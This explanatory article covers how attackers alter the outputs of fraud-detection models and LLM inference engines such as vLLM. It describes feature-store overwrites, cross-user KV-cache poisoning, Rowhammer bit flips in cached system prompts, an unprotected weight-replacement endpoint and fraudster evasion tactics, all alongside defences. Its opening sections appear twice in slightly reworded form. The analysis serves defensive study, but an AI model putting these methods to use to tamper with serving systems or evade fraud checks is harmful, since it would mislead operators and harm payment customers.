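# Securing feature stores and inference engines against manipulation of AI model outputs

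## What feature stores and inference engines do, and why attackers target them

A feature store is a data system that computes, stores and serves the inputs to machine learning models. An inference engine is software that loads a trained model, schedules incoming requests and computes the model's outputs. Companies use feature stores mainly for models that score or rank things, such as fraud detectors and recommendation systems. Open-source inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang run large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

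Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and they usually don't change afterward. An attacker can change the output without changing the weights by altering the input values or the software that does the arithmetic. Output manipulation means causing a deployed model to give an output that its operator's intended data, code and weights would not have produced.

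In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that intruders are moving towards this goal and away from older ones such as gaining higher privileges on a network. Drawing on earlier work, they also judge that for attackers who already have some access to the system, attacking the computers around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. In those attacks, an attacker calculates a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it.

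### From a card payment to a score

When a customer buys a pair of shoes with a credit card, the payment company receives a raw event with a card number, an amount, a merchant, a time, and an internet address. Much of what distinguishes a fraudulent payment from an honest one is in the card's history rather than in that event. A fraud model therefore uses features. Each feature is one input value about a person or thing, such as the number of purchases on the card in the past hour.

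Jobs called transformations turn raw events into features. In *What Is a Feature Store?*, Pienaar and Del Balso sort these jobs by when their data becomes available. A batch transformation runs over data already stored in a warehouse and suits facts that change slowly, such as the cardholder's country. A streaming transformation updates a value as events arrive, which the hourly purchase count needs. Some features depend on the payment itself, such as how its size compares with the customer's usual spending, so the system has to finish computing them while the customer waits.

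The offline store holds months or years of feature values and supplies the training data. The online store is a fast database, often a key-value store such as Redis or DynamoDB, and holds only the latest values for each card or customer. Feast's *Overview*, the architecture page of an open-source feature store, describes two ways to load the online store. A scheduled command loads values from the offline store, which Feast calls materializing, and streaming jobs push values in directly. The registry is the catalogue of feature definitions, data sources and permissions. Automated jobs use it to look up what to compute and where to store the results, and the serving interface uses it to check which values exist and who may access them. An edit to the registry therefore changes what the rest of the system does.

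When the payment arrives, the service that runs the model sends the feature store a card identifier and a list of feature names. A feature server looks up the latest values in the online store and returns them. The service adds any values it computes on the spot, passes the whole list to the model and gets back a score, which a rule turns into an action. Stripe's *How we built it*, a 2023 account of the payment company's fraud product Radar, reports that Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, then lets it through, blocks it or sends it to further checks. No person can review a payment in that interval, so the decision relies on whatever values the online store returns.

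### From a chat message to an answer

When a customer types a question into a company's support chatbot that runs on vLLM, several processes (separately running programs) share the work, as vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes. An API server receives the message over the web. It uses a prompt template, a text pattern specific to the model, to combine the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and the new question into one string, with markers showing who said what. The server then splits the string into tokens, the word fragments a language model works with, and replaces each with a number. In an example from vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a short question about a picture becomes a list of ten integers. The customer normally sees neither the template nor the system prompt.

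The API server sends the numbers through a socket, a channel between programs, to the engine core. According to vLLM's guide to the engine's internals, a scheduler there keeps one queue of waiting requests and one of running requests. It chooses requests for the next step by order of arrival or by priority. The engine core then sends the chosen requests to worker processes, one for each graphics processor (GPU), which hold the weights and do the arithmetic. A server with four GPUs typically runs six processes, and one with eight can run seventeen, with one program accepting bytes from another at every connection between them.

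Each pass through the model yields one new token. The engine appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Done naively this would be very wasteful, because the model would reprocess the entire text for every new token, and the KV cache exists to avoid that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, set out the mechanism. For each token, each attention unit in the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position T, the unit compares that token's query q with the keys of all tokens up to T and uses the results to weight their values:

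attention = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V are tables with one row per token, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Later tokens never affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the engine can keep K and V in GPU memory and compute and add just one new row to each table when a token arrives.

The same saving applies across customers. If ten thousand conversations begin with the same system prompt, the keys and values for that prompt are identical in all of them. vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The hash covers the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extras such as a hash of any attached image. A block therefore matches only if all the text before it matches too, which is necessary because a token's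 keys and values depend on everything before it. When a block matches, the engine reuses the existing copy. When memory runs short, it discards the least recently used blocks.

vLLM's documentation calls this sharing "almost a free lunch" that "won't change model outputs". That is true as long as the stored numbers equal the ones the engine would have computed afresh, and attacks on cached state work by breaking that equality.

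### The output as a function

The payment and the chat message follow the same pattern. Write W for the weights, c for the context that the system fetches, r for the request and S for the serving code. The output is

y = S(W, c, r)

For the payment, r is the raw event and c is the stored features. For the chatbot, r is the customer's message, and c includes the system prompt, the template, any documents the system looks up, and the cached keys and values.

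A toy fraud model shows how little an attacker has to change. Stripe started Radar with simple models such as logistic regression, and a logistic regression with one feature fits on a line:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.8n))

Here n is the number of purchases on the card in the past hour, and the constants are invented for illustration. Seven purchases give a score of 0.83 and one purchase gives 0.04. If the company blocks every purchase that scores above 0.5, an attacker who gets the seven replaced by a one gets the purchase approved without changing W, r or S. A real model with a thousand inputs will usually depend less on any single one, and many changes to c don't affect y. An attacker who controls S can do much more, because the code that produces the output can return any y, whatever W, r and c contain.

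### Why operators cannot freeze everything

Weights are comparatively easy to protect. An operator can compute a fingerprint of the weight file once, when training ends, and compare it whenever a server loads the file. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for this. A chart of the serving stack in Lee's *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) shows the training data and weights as frozen. It shows the deployment, serving infrastructure, requests and user sessions as layers where a defender can still intervene at run time, though an attacker can intervene there too.

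Feature values keep changing, so there is no final version to fingerprint. Stripe's *Shepherd*, an account of the company's newer feature platform, describes offline jobs that write historical data to the serving store and streaming jobs that keep updating it. For 99% of updates, the new value is available within 150 milliseconds. The first model built on the platform, which detects fraud in euro bank payments, reads more than 200 such features. Freezing the store would defeat its purpose, since Stripe wants a sudden spike in a business's transactions to reach the model almost at once. A defender can still check that each write comes from the right job and that the value looks plausible. To check plausibility, Pienaar and Del Balso recommend testing values against a schema and comparing live data with training data. They propose this monitoring for finding faults in data pipelines, and I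 would not expect it to detect a purchase count changed from seven to one, because one is an ordinary number of purchases.

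## What feature stores and inference engines do, and why attackers target them

A feature store is a data system that computes, stores and serves the input values of machine learning models. Companies use feature stores mainly for models that score or rank things, such as fraud detectors and recommendation systems. An inference engine is software that loads a trained model, schedules incoming requests and computes the model's outputs. Open-source inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang run large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

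Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and they usually stay fixed afterward. Someone who can alter the input values, or the software that does the arithmetic, can change the output without changing the weights. Output manipulation means causing a deployed model to give an output that its operator's intended data, code and weights would not have given.

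Smith and Ingram argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that intruders are moving towards this goal and away from older ones such as gaining higher privileges on a network. Drawing on earlier work, they also judge that if an attacker already has some access to the system, attacking the computers around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. In those attacks, the attacker calculates a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it.

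### From a card payment to a score

When a customer buys shoes with a credit card, the payment company receives a raw event containing the card number, amount, merchant, time and IP address. Much of what distinguishes a fraudulent payment from an honest one is in the card's history rather than in that event. A fraud model therefore uses features, which are input values that each describe a person or thing, such as the number of purchases on the card in the past hour.

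Jobs called transformations turn raw events into features. Pienaar and Del Balso's *What Is a Feature Store?* sorts these jobs by when their data becomes available. Batch transformations run on data stored in a warehouse and suit facts that change slowly, such as the cardholder's country. Streaming transformations update values, such as the hourly purchase count, as events arrive. Other features depend on the payment itself, such as how its size compares with the customer's usual spending, so the system must finish computing them while the customer waits.

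The offline store holds months or years of feature values and supplies the training data. The online store is a fast database, often a key-value store such as Redis or DynamoDB, and holds only the latest values for each card or customer. Feast's *Overview*, the architecture page of an open-source feature store, describes two ways to load the online store. A scheduled command copies values from the offline store, which Feast calls materializing, and streaming jobs push values in directly. The registry is the catalogue of feature definitions, data sources and permissions. Automated jobs use it to determine what to compute and where to store the results, and the serving interface uses it to check which values exist and who may have them. An edit to the registry therefore changes how the jobs and the serving interface behave.

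When the payment arrives, the service that runs the model sends the feature store a card identifier and a list of feature names. A feature server looks up the latest values in the online store and returns them. The service adds any values it has to compute at that moment, passes them all to the model and gets back a score, which a rule turns into an action. According to *How we built it*, the payment company Stripe's 2023 account of its fraud product Radar, Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, then lets it through, blocks it or sends it to further checks. No person can review a payment in that time, so a false value in the online store is used in the decision before anyone can check it.

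### From a chat message to an answer

When a customer types a question into a company's support chatbot that runs on vLLM, several processes, or separately running programs, share the work. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes an API server that receives the message over the web. The server uses a prompt template, a text pattern specific to the model, to join the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and the new question into one long string, with markers that identify each speaker's turn. It then cuts the string into tokens, the word fragments a language model works with, and replaces each with a number. In an example from vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a short question about a picture becomes a list of ten integers. The customer normally sees neither the template nor the system prompt.

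The API server sends the numbers to the engine core through a socket, a channel between programs. A scheduler there keeps separate queues of waiting and running requests and picks requests for the next step by order of arrival or priority, according to vLLM's guide to the engine's internals. The engine core sends the chosen requests to worker processes, one for each graphics processor (GPU), which hold the weights and do the arithmetic. A server with four GPUs typically runs six processes, and a deployment with eight can run seventeen. At every connection between these processes, one program accepts bytes from another.

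Each pass through the model yields one new token. The engine appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Done naively this would be very wasteful, because the model would reprocess the entire text for every new token, and the KV cache exists to avoid that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, set out the mechanism. For each token, each attention unit in the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position T, the unit compares that token's query q with the keys of all tokens up to T and uses the results to weight their values:

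attention = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V are tables with one row per token, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Later tokens never affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the engine can keep K and V in GPU memory and, for each new token, compute and add only one row to each table.

The same saving works across customers. If ten thousand conversations begin with the same system prompt, the keys and values for that prompt are the same in all of them. vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extras such as a fingerprint of any attached image. Including the previous hash means that a block matches only if all the text before it matches too, which is necessary because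 a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. When a request matches, the engine reuses the existing copy. When memory runs short, it discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

vLLM's documentation calls this sharing "almost a free lunch" that "won't change model outputs". That is true as long as the stored numbers equal the ones the engine would have computed afresh, and attacks on cached state work by breaking that equality.

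### The output as a function

The payment and the chat message follow the same pattern. Write W for the weights, c for the context that the system fetches, r for the request and S for the serving code. The output is

y = S(W, c, r)

For the payment, r is the raw event and c is the stored features. For the chatbot, r is the customer's message, and c includes the system prompt, the template, any documents the system looks up, and the cached keys and values.

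A toy fraud model shows how little an attacker has to change. Stripe started Radar with simple models such as logistic regression, and a logistic regression with one feature fits on a line:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.8n))

Here n is the number of purchases on the card in the past hour, and the constants are invented for illustration. Seven purchases give a score of 0.83 and one gives 0.04. If the company blocks everything above 0.5, an attacker who gets the seven replaced by a one gets a purchase approved that would have been blocked, without any change to W, r or S. A real model with a thousand inputs will usually depend less on any single one, and many changes to c don't affect y. An attacker who controls S can do much more, because the code that produces the output can return any y, regardless of the weights, context and request.

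### Why operators cannot freeze everything

Weights are comparatively easy to protect. An operator can compute a fingerprint of the weight file when training ends and check it whenever a server loads the file; Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for pre-trained models. A chart of the serving stack in Lee's *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) similarly shows the training data and weights as frozen. It shows the deployment, serving infrastructure, requests and user sessions as layers where a defender can still intervene at run time, but an attacker can intervene at those layers too.

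Feature values keep changing, so a fingerprint cannot record a final version of them. Stripe's *Shepherd*, which covers the company's newer feature platform, describes offline jobs that write historical data to the serving store and streaming jobs that keep updating it, with 99% of updates arriving within 150 milliseconds. A fraud model for euro bank payments, the first built on the platform, reads more than 200 features. Freezing the store would defeat its purpose, because Stripe wants a sudden spike in a business's transactions to reach its models quickly.

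A defender can still check that each write comes from the right job and that the value looks plausible. To find faults in data pipelines, Pienaar and Del Balso recommend monitoring that tests values against a schema and compares live data with training data. Such monitoring would probably miss a purchase count changed from seven to one, because one is also an ordinary count.

An inference engine has to accept requests from strangers, and its processes take data from one another. vLLM's *Security* warns that all vLLM traffic between machines is insecure by default and that operators must put those machines on an isolated network. PyTorch Distributed, the library vLLM uses for this traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. Operators can set an API key, but it protects only some of the server's web addresses. One unprotected address lets a caller replace the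 model's weights while the engine runs. It is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a training program keeps sending the engine new versions of the model. Unless the operator has blocked that address with a proxy in front of the server, a fingerprint checked when the weights were loaded proves little about the weights later.

Cached blocks lie in between. The engine fills a block and then leaves it unchanged until eviction. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) calls such blocks "immutable by convention" because the GPU memory remains fully writable, and neither the hardware nor the operating system prevents overwriting. A fingerprint does make sense here, since the contents should not change. Yamamoto and Matsuura built a checksum that detects any single flipped bit when the scheduler next picks up the block, with negligible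 slowdown.

### Integrity, and the tools for protecting it

Security researchers had identified both systems as assets to protect before vLLM existed. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) used Uber's and Google's machine learning platforms as reference and listed fifteen assets to protect, including the feature store and model serving, both separate from the trained model file. The paper notes that a research project typically has neither, because a data scientist works with a fixed dataset on one machine and hands over a model and a report.

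That may explain why none of the 21 attack techniques they collected from the literature involves editing a live feature value. The techniques evade a model, poison its training or extract private information, and they involve the feature store only as a place that holds training data.

Bitton and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property they violate. Integrity means that only authorised people and programs have created or changed the data, code and outputs. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Copying a customer's purchase history out of the online store breaches confidentiality, crashing the feature server breaches availability, and changing the seven to a one breaches integrity. These categories can overlap. If an attacker causes so many wrong predictions that the operator has to stop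 using the model, Bitton and colleagues count that as an attack on availability, although each wrong prediction is a failure of integrity.

A few further terms recur throughout the subject:

- **Authentication** establishes who or what is making a request, for instance by checking a password or a token.
- **Authorization** decides what an authenticated caller may read or change. A system can do the first well and neglect the second, so that every employee who logs in can edit every feature.
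- **A hash** is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of some data. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint, but the comparison proves something only if the attacker cannot also replace the reference copy.
- **A digital signature** is a value that the holder of a private key computes from some data. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since.
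- **A message authentication code** does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. It is faster to compute, and anyone able to check a code can also forge one.

Signatures and authentication codes show where a value came from, but not whether it is true. An old value with a valid signature passes the check unless the signed data includes a time or a sequence number.

### Four routes to a changed output

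The easiest attack is to supply misleading data through normal use. A fraudster who spreads seven purchases over seven stolen cards gives each card an hourly count of one. The toy model's score drops to 0.04, even though the feature store has worked correctly. The attacker needs only a card or an account and the ability to send requests, as any customer has. Signatures don't prevent this, because every event is genuine and arrives through the proper channel. Zhang and colleagues showed that a similar attack works on chatbots. One user's ordinary queries can steer the answers another user receives if the system shares cached text between users regardless of what originally preceded it.

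Writing to stored state requires more access. The attacker needs an account with write permission, stolen credentials for one, or a service that doesn't require credentials. A false value in the online store takes effect at the next request and lasts until a legitimate update overwrites it. A false value in the offline store reaches live predictions at the next materialization and may also enter the next model's training data. An edit to the registry can change a feature's definition for every card at once. Feast has an authorization manager that reads the token on each request to its servers and applies permission policies, but someone with the password to the underlying database can bypass those servers. In a chatbot, the equivalent targets are the system prompt and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that vLLM can load while running if the operator has enabled that option.

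An attacker who runs code in the serving process controls S and everything the process returns, including the results of any checks it performs on itself. Sometimes network access to an internal port is enough to run that code. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, concerns a vLLM service that passes cached keys and values between machines. The developers intended the service only for private networks, but an attacker who could reach it could take over the server by sending malicious serialized data (program objects packed into bytes). Inference engines have repeatedly unpacked such data unsafely. Write access to certain files can also let an attacker run code. vLLM loads its cache directories without cryptographic checks, and some of the file formats in them can carry executable code. It also accepts plugins, off by default, that can take over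 an existing web address on the server and silently replace its behaviour.

Altering memory, one of the four routes, requires no permission on the victim's software. Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory cells belonging to someone else by reading one row over and over. Seven is 111 in binary, so flipping the leading bit leaves three, which would lower the toy score from 0.83 to 0.17. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory and degraded model accuracy by up to 80%. A later attack altered code instead of numbers. It tampered with one branch of a mathematics library in GPU memory and reduced accuracy from 80% to 0%, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*.

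This Rowhammer attack requires the attacker to be a tenant on the same physical GPU. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, list the conditions for attacking a shared system prompt in vLLM's cache: GDDR6 memory, untrusted tenants on one GPU with no hardware partition between them, and bit flips that go undetected. Some cloud providers rent out cards that meet all these conditions, with error correction switched off. With error correction on, most flips become detectable errors; one test on such a card found 94 detectable errors for each silent corruption. Researchers have not shown Rowhammer flips on GPUs with HBM, a different type of memory.

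Yamamoto and Matsuura injected the bit flips in software, and nobody has yet demonstrated a physical flip in a long-lived cached block. They reported the weakness and proposed a patch in April 2026, but the vLLM maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

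## How fraudsters shape the features that score them

A fraudster who spaces out purchases or spreads them over several stolen cards can reach the same low score as an intruder who overwrites a count in the online feature store. A defence that stops one often does nothing to stop the other.

### How one payment changes later features

Fraud models combine raw and aggregated features, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues explain in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025). Raw features, such as the amount, the card's brand and the merchant's country, describe the payment itself. The fraudster picks some of these values directly, above all the amount. Aggregated features summarise earlier payments on the same card or at the same terminal, the point where a merchant accepts cards.

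A fraudster can still move the aggregates indirectly. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) traced these effects in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, based on work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. If a card's spending over the past hour totals 1,200, including a current payment of 100, lowering that payment to 50 reduces the total to 1,150. It also changes the card's weekly average and any feature computed from it, such as how far the payment lies from that average. Waiting lets older payments drop out of the time window, and switching to another stolen card restarts the payment count at one.

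Working backwards from a desired aggregate is much harder. Melo and colleagues point out that raising a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12 would require moving several other payments into the window, which would change every other aggregate that includes them. Fraudsters also can't see some aggregates, such as the average number of frauds at a terminal over the last few days, an example given in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023).

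Fraudsters can evade a rule by exploiting how a company computes its time windows. *Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut that large streaming systems take to save memory. The system opens a new five-minute window every minute, adds each payment to the counters of all open windows and then discards the payment, instead of looking back exactly five minutes from each payment. Suppose a rule blocks any card with more than four payments in five minutes. A fraudster makes the first payment 50 seconds after one window opens and the fifth 30 seconds after it closes. That is five payments in four minutes and 40 seconds, but the rule doesn't block the card because the first window counts only the first four payments and the next window counts only the last four.

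Gomes and colleagues write that sophisticated fraudsters study and exploit such timing, though they give no figures for how often. Opening a new window every second would mean keeping 300 windows for each count, and would still leave a gap. Their system stores the payments and computes the exact window whenever a new payment arrives. It answers 99.9% of requests within 250 milliseconds, even at a million events per second. This removes the counting error, but a fraudster can still wait until the five minutes have passed.

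### A worked example

Adding the amount to the earlier toy model shows what waiting costs. Let n be the number of earlier purchases on the card in the past hour and a the amount in dollars. The log-odds of fraud are

z = −3 + 0.6n + 0.004a

and the probability of fraud is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constants are again invented, and the company still blocks any payment above 0.5. For a $400 payment after six others, z is −3 + 3.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which gives 0.90.

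| Situation | n in the store | Amount | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster pays about every ten minutes | 6 | $400 | 0.90 | Blocked |
| Fraudster slows down | 1 | $400 | 0.31 | Approved |
| Intruder overwrites the count | 0 | $400 | 0.20 | Approved |
| Stranger's card, true count | 0 | $50 | 0.06 | Approved |
| Stranger's card, false count | 10 | $50 | 0.96 | Blocked |

A fraudster who makes a $400 purchase every ten minutes would take $2,400 an hour if the payments went through. To keep n at 1, the fraudster has to wait just over half an hour between purchases, which reduces the total to a little under $800 an hour.

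A cleverer fraudster would also adjust the amount. The company approves a payment when 0.6n + 0.004a is at most 3, so the largest safe amount is 750 − 150n dollars. At a steady pace with n earlier purchases in each hour, the fraudster takes less than (n + 1)(750 − 150n) dollars an hour. This limit is highest at n = 2, where payments of $450 bring in just under $1,350 an hour. The model fails to stop this fraudster but limits the loss on each card. Switching cards brings n back to 0 and the probability back to 0.20, but requires another stolen card.

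The intruder faces no such limit. As long as the store holds a zero, every payment up to $750 passes, however quickly they come. If the streaming job keeps updating the count, the intruder has to rewrite the zero before each purchase, which a short program could do.

An intruder with write access can also set n to 10 on a stranger's card, which gets an ordinary $50 payment blocked. Lunghi and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that attackers can use false alarms like this to deny service. A fraudster without write access would have to use the stranger's card to raise its count.

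### What simulated attackers could change

Researchers have beaten fraud models in many experiments, but the results apply to real fraudsters only if the simulated attacker could change the same things they can.

The Feedzai study meets that condition. From a sample of about 180 million payments on a real network, Melo and colleagues kept the roughly 34 million made without the card present, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a model built from many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, on features from a production system. Their attacker could change the amount, the time, the location, the network details and the card. Fraud experts helped set how many points each change would use, from 3 for network details to 49 for a completely different card. Making every change at once used 100 points. The software updated the aggregates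 to reflect each change, exactly or by estimate, before the model scored the payment.

Random search with 500 tries succeeded on 20% to 80% of the frauds, depending on the budget. Changing the card was especially effective. A real fraudster would probably do worse, because failed tries had no consequences in the simulation, whereas a fraudster can lose a card after a failed payment.

*FRAUD-RLA* counts every attempt as a real payment. Lunghi and colleagues divide the features into those the attacker controls, those the attacker knows but cannot change, and those the attacker cannot see. A reinforcement learning program chooses values for the features the attacker controls, submits the payment and learns from whether the detector accepts it. In addition to the detector, a rule rejects any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of training values.

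The first experiment used synthetic payments whose features kept their ordinary meaning. Both detectors caught just over 80% of normal frauds. When the attacker could neither see nor control the card and terminal aggregates, the program got 28% of 4,000 frauds past a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and 97% past a neural network. When the attacker could set every feature, success against the random forest rose to 75%.

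The random forest missed about 18% of ordinary frauds anyway, so the program's 28% success rate against it is less alarming than it looks. At 28%, 4,000 attempts mean about 2,880 blocked payments, and in this set-up blocking a payment also blocks the card. But against the neural network, the program succeeded 80% of the time over just its first 300 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues treat each payment as a separate one-step problem, so the attacker's earlier purchases never raise the counts on the next one. The experiment therefore doesn't test the strategy of slowing down.

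*FRAUD-RLA* also includes tests on a public dataset of European card payments from 2013. The dataset's publishers hid most of the original columns using principal component analysis, which turns them into weighted sums labelled V1 to V28. Outsiders cannot tell which of these a fraudster controls, so Lunghi and colleagues assigned control at random. The tests therefore show how an attack weakens as the attacker controls fewer features, but not which features a fraudster controls in practice.

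Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used the same data, which has 284,807 payments and 492 frauds. They had full access to a logistic regression model and moved every feature in the direction that increased its error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original payment, J is the model's error, ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which the error grows, and ε is the step size, set to 2.2. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of 36 altered frauds then tried on a random forest, 34 went undetected.

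In the published example, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53, the time moves by 2.2 seconds, and each of the 28 weighted sums of hidden columns moves by 2.2 units. No fraudster can do that at a checkout, because spending slightly less two seconds later doesn't shift all 28 sums by equal amounts in chosen directions. The experiment better fits an intruder who can write feature values directly and also knows the model or has trained a similar one.

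*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how restricting the changes an attacker can make to a payment record affects the attack's success. In a test on a set of online payments, the attack had to produce valid records, so it couldn't, for example, make a card partly Visa and partly Mastercard. It changed a neural network's decision on an average of 93.7 payments over three runs. When the attack was also limited to fields a customer can change, the average fell to 4.3.

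Loan applications showed the opposite result. A naive attack that ignored the rules produced only 3.7 valid successes, while one that kept the monthly instalment consistent with the loan and changed only what a borrower controls produced 2,832.3. Zeng and colleagues explain the opposite result by how much the features attackers can change overlap with those the model relies on. Borrowers choose the loan amount and state their own income, and the loan model depends heavily on fields like these. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) similarly finds that successful evasions by phishing websites converge on a few influential features that are easy to change.

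Fraudsters can also choose victims whose features help hide the fraud. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) predicted which customers' spending habits would best hide a fraud. Simulated attackers who targeted only those customers' accounts made 54% more money. The paper also describes earlier work by Carminati and colleagues, who evaded detection 60% to 100% of the time by changing little more than the amount and timing of payments. However, the attacker in that work could see the victim's past payments, which in practice means planting malware on the victim's device.

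### Defences against the fraudster and the intruder

The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects impossible values or trims extreme ones. It passes the intruder's n = 0 and the patient fraudster's n = 1 because both are ordinary counts. A tight upper limit might catch the stranger's false count of 10.

Trimming can even make fraud detection worse. Zeng and colleagues tested a version that pulls a value back toward the training average if it is more than three standard deviations away. They scored models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a model ranks every fraud above every honest payment. Under attack, trimming lowered the score from 0.412 to 0.367 on the online payments and from 0.501 to 0.326 on simulated card payments.

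Recomputing the count from the payment log reveals the intruder's change, because the log shows six purchases where the store holds zero, or none where it holds ten. This works only if the intruder cannot also edit the log. It does not catch the patient fraudster, because n is 1 in both the log and the store.

The practical difficulty is that an honest store also disagrees with the log. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, built a pipeline that served features from a Redis database and recomputed the true values from a PostgreSQL event log. Rajula studied delay rather than attackers, but a tampering check would make the same comparison. The age of a served value has an upper bound:

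age ≤ L + W + d

L is the delay before an event reaches the pipeline, W is the interval between recalculations, and d is the delay in reading the value. One feature had an L of 15 seconds and a W of 10 seconds, so its value could be 25 seconds old before any reading delay. A burst of purchases in that time would make the stored count too low even if nobody had tampered with it. A sensible check would therefore recompute the value as of the store's last update, not the current time.

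Setting too strict an age limit on features can also cause wrong decisions. Rajula's pipeline discarded any feature older than a set limit and used the last acceptable value instead. With the limit at 45% of the theoretical maximum age, 35% of decisions were wrong; at 55%, none were. These results come from synthetic events and a simple threshold rule, so the percentages won't apply to a bank. But they suggest that a company could cause more wrong decisions than the intruder if it discards every value that fails a strict comparison.

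Some companies could calculate features less often, so that a fraudster cannot adjust them during an attack. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) measured the cost of such delay with data from the Spanish bank BBVA, although they were trying to save computing rather than test a defence. Their model saved €190,000 over 1.852 million payments compared with the bank's existing system. Recalculating card histories only every 35 days kept the same gain in precision (the share of alerts that are real frauds) but reduced the saving by €67,000. Recalculating every seven days preserved most of the benefit.

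Delaying updates works for features that track slow-changing habits, such as the average size of a cardholder's purchases. It would make the hourly count useless, because the count would stay at its old value throughout a burst of fraud. Delay may also help an intruder who inserts a false value, which could remain in place for seven days if updates are weekly.

An independent source helps more when the customer supplies the original information. On the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, Felipe Almeida suggests replacing what users state with older data from a trusted source. This stops borrowers from changing the feature by filling in a form differently, but an intruder can still overwrite the stored copy undetected unless the company compares it with the source.

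Almeida's most drastic suggestion is to drop exploitable features from the model. If the company removes n from the toy model, the fraudster gains nothing by overwriting it, but can make $400 payments as fast as the shop accepts them unless the company retrains the model to compensate. Almeida says dropping features reduces performance but gives no figures. Grouping values into coarse bands is a milder option, though attackers may discover the bands' boundaries.

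*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives a more exact version of this advice for malware detection. It recommends using only features that are hard for an attacker to modify, or else features that an attacker can only increase, with a classifier whose risk score never falls as those features increase. A fraudster can lower an hourly purchase count by waiting, so it fails the second test. A count over several months comes closer because lowering it takes a much longer wait, but a new card still resets it.

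Adversarial training, which adds simulated attacks to the training data, targets the fraudster more directly. In tests by Melo and colleagues, it prevented losses in detection performance of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing. On data without attacks, the adversarially trained models performed 4% to 7% worse. Zeng and colleagues found adversarial training the best defence they tested for a neural network on constrained data. It raised the score under attack from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans.

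Almeida regards frequent retraining as the only sustainable answer at scale, because fraudsters will always find new gaps. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues warn that retraining can give recent payments a large influence on the model, which may let fraudsters corrupt its training. Retraining also does not protect a model from an intruder who inserts false feature values, because the model cannot distinguish a false value, such as a zero, from a real one.

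Monitoring the model's decisions can reveal either attacker, but only if the attack is large. Almeida proposes an alert that fires when the rate of denied card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below the same figure a week earlier. If a company normally denies 1,000 purchases in that time and its volume is steady, the alert fires only when denials fall by more than 200. An intruder working on one card would cause a far smaller drop. The alert also fires only when the rate falls, so it would miss an intruder who gets strangers' cards blocked. Separate charts for online purchases or particular groups of customers make smaller attacks easier to see. Once staff confirm an attack, they can switch to a fallback model that doesn't use the exploited features.

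### Why access control stops only the intruder

To change n, the intruder has to write to the online store from outside the job responsible for that feature. A permission check can block the write, and a signature on each feature value can expose it. Neither measure changes legitimate values, so neither reduces the model's accuracy.

The fraudster's purchases also lead to writes to the online store, but these are true values from the right job. The company could refuse them only if it stopped counting real payments. When it approves the patient fraudster at n = 1, the output is what the intended data, code and weights should produce. The error is that the model scores slow spending as probably honest, and correcting it takes different features, different weights or a person to investigate the payment.

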